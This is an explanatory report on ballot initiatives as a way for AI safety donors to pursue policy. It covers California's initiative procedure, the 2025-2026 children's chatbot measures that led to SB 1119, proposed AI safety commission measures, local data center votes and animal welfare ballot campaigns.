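# Ballot initiatives as a spending route to AI safety policy

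## How a ballot initiative works and why AI safety donors consider one

A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional change that citizens put to a public vote by collecting signatures. In the United States it exists only in states and localities; the country has never held a national vote on an issue. *Direct Democracy and Ballot Measures* (Matsusaka, 2025) traces its spread to the early twentieth century, when reformers in both parties wanted voters to be able to bypass legislatures that they believed were controlled by industrial corporations and city political machines. California adopted the initiative at a special election in October 1911. Californians have since used it to cap property taxes, fund stem cell research and settle the employment status of ride-hailing drivers.

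AI safety donors, who want government to guard against serious harm from advanced AI, have also begun to consider ballot initiatives. They focus mostly on California, where the largest AI companies cluster and where the governor vetoed two prominent AI bills in 2024 and 2025.

### Initiatives, referendums and referred measures

An initiative is a citizen petition to put a new measure to voters. A popular referendum, also called a veto referendum, also starts with a petition, but it asks voters whether to keep or repeal a law the legislature has passed. In California, its backers have only 90 days from the law's enactment to get a title, print petitions and hand in signatures. Because a popular referendum can only repeal an AI law, not write one, it is more useful to AI companies than to safety donors.

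Legislatures put most measures on American ballots without a petition, often because a state constitution requires a public vote on any amendment. *California Ballot Measures*, an inventory by the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, lists approval rates between 1910 and 2024 of 69 percent for these referred measures and 36 percent for initiatives. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, since a measure that has already passed the legislature tends to have fewer organized opponents.

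An initiative can either make ordinary law, as an initiated statute, or change the state constitution, as an initiated constitutional amendment. Ordinary legislation cannot override an amendment, but an amendment usually needs more signatures. In California, a statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor (546,651 for the 2026 ballot), and an amendment needs 8 percent (874,641). California also gives initiated statutes unusual protection, because the legislature may change them only with the voters' approval unless the initiative itself permits changes without a new vote.

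States also differ in what happens once officials have verified the signatures. A direct initiative goes straight to the voters, as in California. An indirect initiative goes to the legislature first and reaches the ballot only if the legislature does not pass it. Ballotpedia's *What states allow citizens to initiate ballot measures* (2024) lists 21 states that allow initiated statutes. Fourteen have the direct form and nine the indirect, with two states offering both. Ballotpedia's *State legislatures approved 10 of 33 indirect initiated state statutes* (2025) counts ten of 33 that legislatures approved from 2018 to 2025, which gave the proponents their law without a statewide campaign. All ten were in three of the nine indirect-initiative states.

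### The California procedure

Proponents first need a text, which must keep to one subject. They can hire lawyers to write it or ask the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's drafting office, which will help if 25 voters sign the request and the measure has a reasonable chance of reaching the ballot. The proponents then file the text with the attorney general and pay $2,000, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies within two years.

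After proponents file an initiative, the public can comment on it on the attorney general's website for 30 days. The proponents may amend their text during that period and for five days after it, as long as the changes are "reasonably germane" to the original subject (California Secretary of State, *Statewide Initiative Guide*, 2017). After those 35 days, they cannot change the text, even to correct a definition, without starting again.

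While the comment period runs, the state's Department of Finance and the Legislative Analyst, a nonpartisan adviser to the legislature, start estimating what the measure would cost or bring in for state and local government. They have 50 days from filing. The attorney general then has 15 days to write the title and summary that appear on every petition. This step is risky for proponents because the attorney general is an elected politician and the title may be the first thing a voter reads. Kamal's *The long and winding road to the ballot* describes a parents' rights group that sued over the title "Restricts Rights of Transgender Youth". A judge upheld the wording, and the group later failed to gather enough signatures.

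Proponents can start collecting signatures only after the attorney general has issued the title, and they have at most 180 days to collect them. Once they have a quarter of the required signatures, they must notify the Secretary of State, who is the state's chief elections officer. Both houses of the legislature then hold joint hearings, where legislators can criticize the measure but cannot amend it or keep it off the ballot.

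County officials then have eight working days to count the signatures. If the statewide total is high enough, each county has 30 working days to verify a random sample of 500 signatures or 3 percent of those filed, whichever is greater. The Secretary of State uses the samples to project the number of valid signatures. The measure is eligible for the ballot if the projection is above 110 percent of the requirement and fails if it is below 95 percent. If the projection is in between, the counties must check every signature. California's *Elections Code section 9031* now gives them 60 working days to do this, up from 30 in 2017.

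An eligible measure does not qualify for the ballot until the 131st day before the general election, and its proponents may withdraw it until then. It passes with a simple majority. If voters approve two measures that conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails.

California's Secretary of State publishes suggested deadlines for each election, and Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* lists them. The deadlines for the November 3, 2026 ballot were as follows.

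| Step | If the random sample settles the matter | If counties must check every signature |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents file the text | August 13, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| Attorney general issues the title; circulation begins | October 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Proponents hand in signatures | April 17, 2026 | January 12, 2026 |
| Counties report the sample | June 18, 2026 | March 17, 2026 |
| Counties finish the full check | – | June 18, 2026 |
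| Last day for qualification | June 25, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |

The dates in the two columns are three months apart, and a campaign does not know in advance which will apply. A cautious campaign plans for the earlier dates or collects enough extra signatures to exceed 110 percent.

Under a 2011 law, voters decide initiatives only in November of even-numbered years or at a statewide special election. The next regular ballot is therefore on November 7, 2028, and 131 days before it is June 29, 2028. If the Secretary of State keeps the intervals used for 2026, proponents who want the full 180 days for circulation should file by mid-August 2027, or by mid-May to leave time for a full check of the signatures. The number of signatures they need will also change, because it will be based on the votes cast for governor in November 2026.

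If a petition misses the deadline for one ballot, its backers must wait two years for the next. According to the California Secretary of State, a proposal for home loans to University of California staff is already eligible for the 2028 ballot. It received its title in November 2025, but its signatures needed a full check, which ended on October 2, 2026, more than three months too late for that year's ballot.

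### How often initiatives succeed

In California, proponents have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began in 1911, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Of these, 19 percent collected enough signatures, and 35 percent of the 401 that reached the ballot passed. Overall, roughly one submission in fifteen became law.

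The count of 401 measures in the California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year*, which runs to January 2025, includes four that proponents withdrew and one that the legislature adopted itself. Voters decided the other 396 and approved 140. This small correction does not change the percentages.

The 19 percent figure is a poor guide to the prospects of a well-funded campaign. Filing costs only $2,000, so the figure includes many measures with little chance of success. Of the five measures in circulation in the autumn of 2026, three came from one proponent, and one of those three would have led to a vote on constitutional rights to psilocybin and paranoia. A campaign that can pay people to gather signatures should expect to do much better at that stage.

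The 35 percent is a fairer guide because it covers only measures with enough support to reach the ballot, but it pools more than a century of elections. According to the same official table, 44 of the 299 initiatives that received a title between 2015 and 2024 collected enough signatures, about 15 percent. Voters approved 18 of the 38 they decided, or 47 percent. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the historical pass rate somewhat understates the chances of a measure that reaches the ballot today, while the chance of a submitted initiative becoming law has hardly changed, at 6 percent.

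### The vetoes and the new money

Governor Newsom signed more than twenty AI-related bills in two years, by Klaus and colleagues' count, but the donors' complaint concerns the strongest bills. In 2024 the legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have placed safety duties on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The bill divided the industry, and Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which grew out of a report by experts the state had asked for guidance. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

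The pattern repeated in 2025 with chatbots. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot, one that simulates a human relationship, if it could foreseeably harm them. Newsom called the harms "abhorrent" but vetoed the bill, arguing in a letter quoted in Government Technology's *Statewide AI Safety Measure Emerges for California Youth* (2026) that it would in effect ban the technology for minors. He instead signed SB 243, which requires companies to disclose that their companion chatbots are not human, have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, and have the chatbot remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

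Within a week of the second veto, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, had filed much of the bill's language as an initiative. It was one of several AI proposals filed for the November 2026 ballot, but none reached the ballot. The filing showed frontier AI donors how quickly a vetoed bill can become a petition, though most of them are focused on issues other than child safety.

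Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a measure on the 2028 ballot would bypass a different governor, who might sign what Newsom vetoed. His vetoes help explain where the idea of an initiative came from, but they are a weaker reason to pursue one now.

In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on AI politics, Leicht expected employees of frontier AI developers to become very rich as their companies went public, and many of them to spend on policy. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its employees had already made more than $880,000 in federal donations by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave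 $1 million to Public First, a political committee that favors AI regulation, and that five other employees together gave it more than $2 million.

Leicht worries that few organizations can use such sums well. In one New York congressional primary, rival AI groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a candidate who favored regulation, and the early favorite won anyway. Donors who have watched such a race have some reason to want a vote on the policy itself.

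### The case for and against

Supporters point out that an initiative that wins a majority becomes law without the governor's signature or a vote in the legislature. The proponents also write the text, and no committee can trade parts of it away. Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed initiatives as an option for philanthropists, counted that control among the main advantages over lobbying, along with a fixed decision date. In California, the legislature can then amend the law on its own only as far as the initiative's amendment clause allows. Initiatives can also absorb a great deal of money. Campaigns spent $4.2 billion on California ballot measures between 2000 and 2020, by Matsusaka's figures, almost three times the amount spent on state legislative races. Matsusaka also concludes that businesses fare worse under direct democracy than in legislatures, because lobbying and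 campaign contributions do not work on a whole electorate. The study cited for this found that initiatives hostile to business far outnumber friendly ones, which is encouraging for AI safety donors, though a count of proposals does not show how many passed.

However, an initiative is less likely to pass than the popularity of AI regulation might suggest. Klaus and colleagues point out that voters in doubt tend to vote no, and their 2025 polling found Californians almost evenly split on whether AI companions for family members worried them. The cost is also large and hard to predict, because it depends on how hard opponents fight. Corporations supplied $2.0 billion of the $4.2 billion in Matsusaka's total, and AI companies could afford a long campaign. When Washington State voted on a carbon tax in 2018, supporters raised more than $16 million, opponents spent $31.5 million, and the measure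 lost by 57 percent to 43. Even a measure that wins may be hard to adapt. On the timetable above, the wording of a 2028 measure would be final by late September 2027 at the latest, more than 13 months before the vote, and AI will have changed a good deal by then. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* presents the legislature's power to amend an initiated statute later as a partial remedy. In California, the legislature has that power only if the proponents write it into the measure. Common Sense Media's 2025 measure allowed amendments by simple majority, while a rival measure from OpenAI required two-thirds.

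## AI measures on the ballot and proposed for it, 2025 to 2026

Common Sense Media's initiative never reached the voters, but within a year California had a law on children and chatbots that drew on it. Before the law passed, the group merged its initiative with one from OpenAI, fell out with some of its allies and left the subject to the legislature.

### Two rival measures for children

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. The initiative it filed a week later went further than the bill. The Legislative Analyst's Office summary, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), lists a ban on offering certain AI products to children, a new state system for regulating AI products and a fund to help pay for it. Schools would have had to ban internet-enabled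 devices during lessons. Both the state and private individuals could have sued for money.

OpenAI responded with its own measure on December 5, 2025. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* names Thomas Hiltachk as the filer, acting for the company. The measure largely repeated SB 243, the disclosure law Newsom had already signed.

OpenAI's measure would have changed little itself, but it could have blocked Common Sense Media's stricter one even if a majority approved both. According to the news site CalMatters, each measure stipulated that only the one with more yes votes would take effect. Many voters who wanted chatbot rules would presumably have voted for both, and OpenAI's measure would have canceled its rival if it finished even slightly ahead. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative for this reason.

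### The merger

OpenAI and Common Sense Media settled before either had begun a signature drive. On January 9, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two would back a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The group's founder, James Steyer, said that competing measures would have confused voters. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was interested in the partnership because it needed trust and Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Two people with knowledge of the deal said OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to a news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

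Common Sense Media made large concessions in the merged measure, which dropped the school phone ban and a rule that would have kept minors away from any chatbot capable of erotic conversation. It also dropped families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. The measure would still have gone well beyond SB 243 by requiring companies to estimate every user's age, submit to yearly independent audits, offer parental controls and stop targeting advertising at children.

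Common Sense Media described itself as the author of the merged text, but the text was formally an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. The law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk sent the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) to the attorney general on January 8, one day before the 35-day window for changes closed. Amending the existing initiative spared the sponsors a new filing, but it also left OpenAI's lawyer as the proponent, with the legal power to withdraw the measure.

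The measure was a statutory initiative, so it needed 546,651 signatures. The filed text amends the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary law. The attorney general's official title, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), labels it an "initiative statute", and LAO's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) also calls it a statutory initiative. Some news reports got this wrong. CalMatters wrote that it would amend the state constitution and need 874,641 signatures, and KQED also described it as a constitutional change.

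The error mattered because Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected that a constitutional amendment would be too hard to revise. The measure was not a constitutional amendment, but his worry was partly justified. Its amendment clause required a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature, and it allowed only changes "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". Common Sense Media had also given up the simple-majority clause in its original proposal.

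### The objections

On February 4, 2026, eight advocates for child safety and technology regulation wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees. Their letter raised eight objections (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026), and the filed text supports some of them much better than others.

They were right that the central definition was narrow. Companies had to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm", which the measure limited to serious bodily injury resulting from self-harm, suicide or attempted suicide, or threatened violence. If a chatbot left a child severely depressed but physically unhurt, that harm would not have met the definition. A few duties were broader, such as taking reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders, but the risk assessments and most safeguards depended on the definition.

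The objection about enforcement was also sound. Families would have kept their existing right to sue over the duties in SB 243, but only the attorney general could have enforced the new ones. The penalty would have been at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct and false information. Those sums would deter a company of OpenAI's size only if the state could count a very large number of violations. The full audit reports would have been confidential, so parents could not have used them to compare products.

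Bennett and colleagues also warned that the amendment clause would lock in weak rules while the technology changed. The measure's statement of purpose mentioned support for "economic progress", which would have given a company an argument in court against any later amendment that was costly to comply with.

The letter overstated other problems. It said that companies had to alert parents only when a chatbot was certain that a child would come to severe harm, but the text required an alert when an account showed "a material risk" of such harm. The letter also said that the measure appeared to prevent class actions over harm to children. The relevant clause states that individual suits under other laws may continue and excludes class actions from that assurance, but it does not expressly ban them, so a court would have had to decide whether they were allowed.

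Some of the anger was about how the deal was made. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media. The tactics also puzzled Bennett, because sponsors who plan to bargain with the legislature usually start with a very strong proposal.

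### From the shelved measure to Adam's Law

The sponsors halted the initiative in February 2026. Steyer had told Axios in January that he would ideally like the legislature to pass similar rules quickly, which would save the cost of a campaign. Time was also short, because the attorney general issued the title on February 10, only 66 days before the state's suggested date for handing in signatures. The law allows 180 days.

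The measure had been shelved but not withdrawn. In a March letter, more than two dozen organizations, including Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw it and dissolve its ballot measure committee. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which also signed, quoted the letter's argument that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". By its count, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

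Adam Billen, Encode AI's co-executive director, explained the concern in Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*. He said OpenAI had $10 million in the committee and could threaten to buy the signatures if legislators passed something it disliked. The threat was plausible in March, but it would have weakened quickly as the deadlines approached. By April 14, three days before the suggested date for signatures, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups, already referred to the ballot proposals in the past tense. The Chamber wanted changes to Padilla's new bill, but it preferred to negotiate in the legislature rather than through the ballot.

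That bill, SB 1119, became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support.

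The table compares the vetoed bill, as described in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), with the merged initiative and the law's final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (shelved 2026) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No companion chatbot for minors if it could foreseeably engage in listed behavior | Yearly risk assessments and reasonable steps to reduce the risks | Risk assessment before each new or substantially changed chatbot, and reasonable measures against listed behavior |
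| Harm covered | Encouraging self-harm, drug use or violence; unsupervised therapy; excessive flattery; and others | Mainly significant physical injury | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; serious privacy intrusions; illegal discrimination |
| Romance and sex | No erotic or sexually explicit interaction | Limits on romantic role-play that is sexually explicit or disrupts real relationships | Measures against any show of romantic interest in a child, and against obscene material |
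| Time limits | None | Parents may set them | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Later changes by the legislature | By ordinary bill | By two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes | By ordinary bill |

SB 1119 also restored much of the enforcement that the merger had given up. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. According to Padilla's office, families can sue over violations that include failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default settings and the prevention of harmful outputs. The law is weaker than the initiative on audits, because the initiative would have required every audit report to be sent to the attorney general, who must have cause to request one under SB 1119.

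AI companies influenced the result without running a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, but the final text exempts companies that bar minors from only most of its duties. They must still either determine their users' ages or apply protections for children to everyone, and publish how they do so.

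It is hard to say how much credit the initiative deserves for this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that the bill and a parallel one sought to build on the initiative's framework, and the bill and the initiative have much in common, including crisis protocols and audits. But Newsom had already promised in his veto message to work on a bill in 2026, and both Padilla and Bauer-Kahan wanted one, so some law was likely even without the initiative. The initiative probably influenced the law's structure and may have made it easier to get OpenAI's support, while the critics' objections led to a final text that went further than what OpenAI had agreed to in January.

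### Measures against OpenAI and on catastrophic risk

The two measures Alexander Oldham filed for the 2026 ballot would have interested frontier AI donors more. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes one that would have created an independent state commission. According to CalMatters, the commission could have slowed or stopped a model's development if commissioners suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians.

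Oldham's other measure and one from Poornima Ramarao dealt with nonprofits that turn into for-profit companies, as OpenAI was planning to do. Ramarao's late son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and publicly criticized it. Both measures would have required such organizations to dedicate all their assets to the benefit of humanity, and would have created a commission able to shut down AI models. One would also have let the commission revoke a conversion.

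OpenAI complained about Oldham to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, and Oldham withdrew both measures. Ramarao's measure also failed to reach the ballot. It faced the added difficulty that voters would have had to reopen a settlement with two states. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure after the company promised to put roughly a quarter of its assets into a nonprofit.

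This shows that a company can challenge a measure's proponent long before an election, so a donor who backs a similar measure should have the campaign's disclosures in order before the measure is filed. It doesn't show how much the public supports a powerful AI regulator, because no one voted on the proposal.

### The data center votes of November 2026

Californians had no statewide AI measure to decide in November 2026, but voters in many towns and counties decided whether to restrict data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction, on ballots in ten states on November 3. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*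 (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents of the data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Such a lopsided result suggests that voters will act against the AI industry when they expect it to hurt them. It is also evidence against the idea that promises of investment and jobs are enough to win people over. But it is a poor guide to how a campaign on frontier AI would do, for several reasons.

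Most importantly, the voters were deciding about data centers rather than AI safety. A resident can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices while having no view on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The drawbacks of a data center are also local, while most of its benefits go elsewhere. A statewide rule on AI models would partly reverse this, because many voters use the models and opponents could warn that the rule would make them worse or more expensive.

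Klaus and colleagues observe that people in doubt tend to vote no, which makes a new and technical AI law harder to pass. But in a dispute over a data center, a doubtful resident can keep the town as it is by siding against the developer, even if that means voting yes on a restriction.

The places that voted were also not typical. Local measures probably appear mostly where residents have already organized against a project, so the results are weaker evidence about other towns in the same states, and weaker still about California as a whole.

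The last difference is how much opponents are likely to spend. A developer that loses in one town can often build in another, so a single local vote matters less to the industry. A California law on frontier AI would affect the main product of several very large companies, which would have much more reason to fight it. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, the successful initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

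A donor can reasonably take the data center votes as a sign that hostility to the AI industry is widespread enough to justify paying for statewide polling on a specific text, but not as a substitute for that polling.

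## What animal welfare campaigns achieved at the ballot

The data center votes all took place on one day, so they provide little evidence of what a movement can gain by using the ballot for years. Farm animal campaigners have used it since 2002, mostly because legislatures with strong farm lobbies would not pass the laws they wanted. Their campaigns are the closest long-running precedent for what AI safety donors have in mind.

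### The votes since 2002

The early measures targeted the confinement of farm animals. A gestation crate is a metal stall too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn around in, a veal crate confines a calf in much the same way, and a battery cage holds several hens with little room to move. The Humane Society of the United States, a national advocacy group, led or supported most of these campaigns. Later measures targeted slaughterhouses, large farms and foie gras, the liver of ducks or geese fattened by force-feeding.

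| Year | Place | What the measure would ban | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Florida (Amendment 10) | Gestation crates | 55% |
| 2006 | Arizona (Proposition 204) | Gestation and veal crates | 62% |
| 2008 | California (Proposition 2) | Confinement that stops pigs, calves and hens from moving freely | 63% |
| 2016 | Massachusetts (Question 3) | Similar confinement, and sales of food produced that way | 78% |
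| 2018 | California (Proposition 12) | Confinement below set space limits, and sales of food produced that way | 63% |
| 2024 | Denver | Slaughterhouses | 36% |
| 2024 | Sonoma County, California | Large livestock farms | 15% |
| 2026 | Washington, DC | Force-feeding for foie gras, and its sale | 73% |
| 2026 | Denver | The same | 67% |

The campaigners started in Florida in 2002, where they had few opponents. Very few farms there had gestation crates, so almost no one stood to lose money. The campaigners won with 55 percent of the vote, which would not be enough today because Florida has since raised the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60 percent.

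In 2008, supporters of California's Proposition 2 spent roughly $10 million, and the egg industry and its allies spent about $9 million against it. Opposition funding was much smaller in two later campaigns. In Massachusetts in 2016, supporters had about $2.7 million and opponents $0.3 million. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)* records $13.3 million raised in support and $0.7 million in opposition. Yet the yes vote in California hardly changed between the two measures, falling from 63.4 to 62.7 percent. The measures were not identical, but the comparison suggests that the $9 million spent against Proposition 2 had very little effect on the vote.

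That may be why farm groups stayed out of the 2018 campaign. The Association of California Egg Farmers and the National Pork Producers Council both opposed Proposition 12, but neither formed a committee to fight it. The $0.7 million came from an animal rights group, the Humane Farming Association, which objected that the measure would let farmers keep hens in cages until 2022 and then give each bird only about a square foot. PETA also opposed it. The official opposition to a measure can therefore come from purists in the same movement, as nearly happened to Common Sense Media when its allies turned against its deal with OpenAI.

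The largest donor to Proposition 12 was the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave $4 million. It was affiliated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has also been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. The fund gave $3 million of that on October 2, five weeks before the election (California Secretary of State, 2018). Deborah Stone, an individual donor, gave $2.65 million, and the Humane Society gave about $2.2 million in cash and services. The campaign spent about $1.76 per yes vote.

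The 2024 defeats show the limits of public sympathy. Denver had one slaughterhouse, an employee-owned lamb plant, and its workers became the most visible opponents. In Sonoma County, the measure targeted dairy and poultry farms, many of them family businesses that local voters knew. Opponents far outspent supporters in both places, but more advertising would not have solved the problems of a measure that got 15 percent of the vote.

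Pro-Animal Future, the group behind the Denver slaughterhouse ban measure, proposed a foie gras ban there two years later. *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026) quotes results from The Humane League, another animal charity, showing 67.4 percent support in Denver and 73.2 percent in Washington. Support in Denver was 31 points higher than for the slaughterhouse ban, mainly because of what voters were asked to ban. The slaughterhouse ban threatened local jobs and seemed like a judgment on anyone who eats lamb, while few people in Denver had ever eaten foie gras. Denver's electorate differs somewhat between presidential and midterm elections, but not by enough to explain the swing.

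The Washington campaign also succeeded at the ballot after other methods had failed. Activists had protested outside restaurants since 2023, but new ones started serving foie gras, and lobbying the city council had not worked either (Rathke, 2026, *Initiatives Still Work, just not Always*). The initiative passed despite opposition from well-known chefs, including José Andrés, and restaurants that break the law face fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Opponents have said they will sue, and Knox (2026) cautions in *Washington, DC set to ban foie gras after viral campaign* that barriers remain.

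A much more ambitious Oregon petition to ban hunting, fishing, livestock farming and animal research did not reach the ballot because its backers did not collect enough valid signatures, according to *Oregon's IP 28 won't be on November ballots* (Shumway, 2026).

### From Proposition 2 to Proposition 12

Proposition 2 won easily but was badly drafted. It required that pigs, calves and hens be able to lie down, stand up, fully extend their limbs and turn around freely (animallaw.info, *California Proposition 2*, 2008). It set no minimum area, and egg farmers complained that they could not tell what housing would comply. It also made no state agency responsible for enforcement, which left the job to local police and prosecutors.

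The measure also covered only farms in California. A producer in Iowa could keep using battery cages and sell the eggs in Los Angeles more cheaply than a local farmer who had rebuilt a barn. The legislature partly closed this gap by banning the sale of eggs in the shell from hens kept below Proposition 2's standard. Regulators interpreted the ban as requiring 0.8 square feet per hen, which a farmer could provide in a cage. The Humane Farming Association therefore had some grounds to argue in 2018 that voters had thought they were banning cages and that millions of hens were still in them.

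Proposition 12 kept the earlier standard for freedom of movement and added minimum space requirements. Each calf raised for veal must have at least 43 square feet, each breeding pig 24 and each hen one. From 2022, hens must also live in cage-free housing, where they can roam and have perches, nest boxes and places to scratch and dust-bathe. The measure relied on guidelines the egg industry had published in 2017 for the details of that housing. Using these guidelines made compliance easier to check and meant that many producers already knew the standard.

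The larger change was the ban on sales. Proposition 12 bars businesses in California from knowingly selling eggs, veal or uncooked pork from animals kept in conditions that break the state's rules, wherever the farm is. The pork industry sued over the ban's effect on farms in other states, and the Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2023.

The measure exempts hot dogs, pizzas and other combination products, and it still lets farmers confine a sow closely for the five days before she is due to give birth and while she nurses. A shop also has a defense if it relied in good faith on a supplier's written certificate. These limits presumably made the measure easier to defend and enforce but weakened its protection of animals.

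### Deals made under threat of a measure

Some of the movement's gains came from initiatives that never reached a ballot. Ohio farm groups expected a measure like Proposition 2, so in 2009 they persuaded the legislature to refer a constitutional amendment creating a Livestock Care Standards Board to set the rules for farm animals. Voters approved the amendment. The farm groups expected the board to be friendlier to them than the Humane Society would be.

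The Humane Society responded with an initiative that would have forced the board to adopt minimum standards. By June 2010 it had collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. Just before the signatures were due, Governor Ted Strickland brokered a deal. The Humane Society dropped its initiative, and in return the farm groups accepted an end to veal crates by 2017, a halt to permits for new battery cage farms and a phase-out of gestation crates. The deal also included steps against cockfighting and abusive dog breeding.

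Both sides had good reason to settle. The Humane Society had won in California less than two years earlier, so its threat was credible, and settling saved it from paying for a second expensive campaign. The farm groups got a long phase-out, with existing pig farms allowed to use gestation crates until the end of 2025. Ohio also did not ban the sale of food from animals kept in crates and cages in other states. Colorado in 2008 and Michigan in 2009 also passed confinement laws after the Humane Society raised the prospect of a ballot measure.

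The state victories changed what the egg industry wanted from Congress. In 2011 its main trade association joined the Humane Society in asking for a single national standard for hen housing, because its members faced different rules in different states. Pork and beef groups opposed the bill because they feared Congress would regulate them next, and it never passed.

### What the laws changed for animals and shoppers

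Full enforcement of Proposition 12 on pork began only in January 2024, more than five years after the vote. State agencies were supposed to issue regulations by September 2019, but they had still not finished in January 2022, when a Sacramento judge delayed enforcement against pork retailers until six months after the final rules.

Enforcement also requires inspectors to check farms outside the state that sell to Californians. This is partly why the official analysis that the California Secretary of State published for voters in 2018 estimated that enforcement would cost up to $10 million a year. Taxpayers pay that cost, which at the upper end is nearly as much each year as supporters spent on the whole campaign.

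The evidence on prices is better than the evidence on animals. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that the new hen housing rules at first raised egg prices in three California markets by about a third. By the last six months of their study, which ended in September 2016, the increase had shrunk to about 9 percent. The California Farm Bureau's claim of a 33 percent rise, which the San Francisco Chronicle repeated in an editorial against Proposition 12, was close to the early effect but well above the later one. Mullally and Lusk also found that California had about 35 percent fewer laying hens by mid-2016 than it would otherwise have had, so some production had moved or ended rather than improved.

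The economists Hannah Hawkins, Shawn Arita and Seth Meyer reported in 2024 that California prices for the pork cuts the law covers rose by about 20 percent on average after enforcement began. Opponents who warned of higher prices were right, but neither rise came with the severe shortages that some of them also predicted.

The effect on animals is harder to isolate. About 40 percent of American laying hens lived in cage-free housing by 2024, up from a small minority when Proposition 2 passed. State laws account for part of this increase, as do the promises that campaigners won from food companies. Supporters of Proposition 12 told voters that more than 200 companies, including Walmart and McDonald's, had already committed to cage-free products. The laws and promises probably reinforced each other, since a company can keep its promise more easily when its competitors must follow the same rule.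 The share of cage-free hens also does not measure welfare directly, because hens can still suffer in crowded barns.

Supporters spent a modest total of about $26 million on the three measures of 2008, 2016 and 2018. Proposition 12 alone changed the rules for everyone who sells eggs, veal or fresh pork in California, the country's most populous state.

### The attempts in Congress

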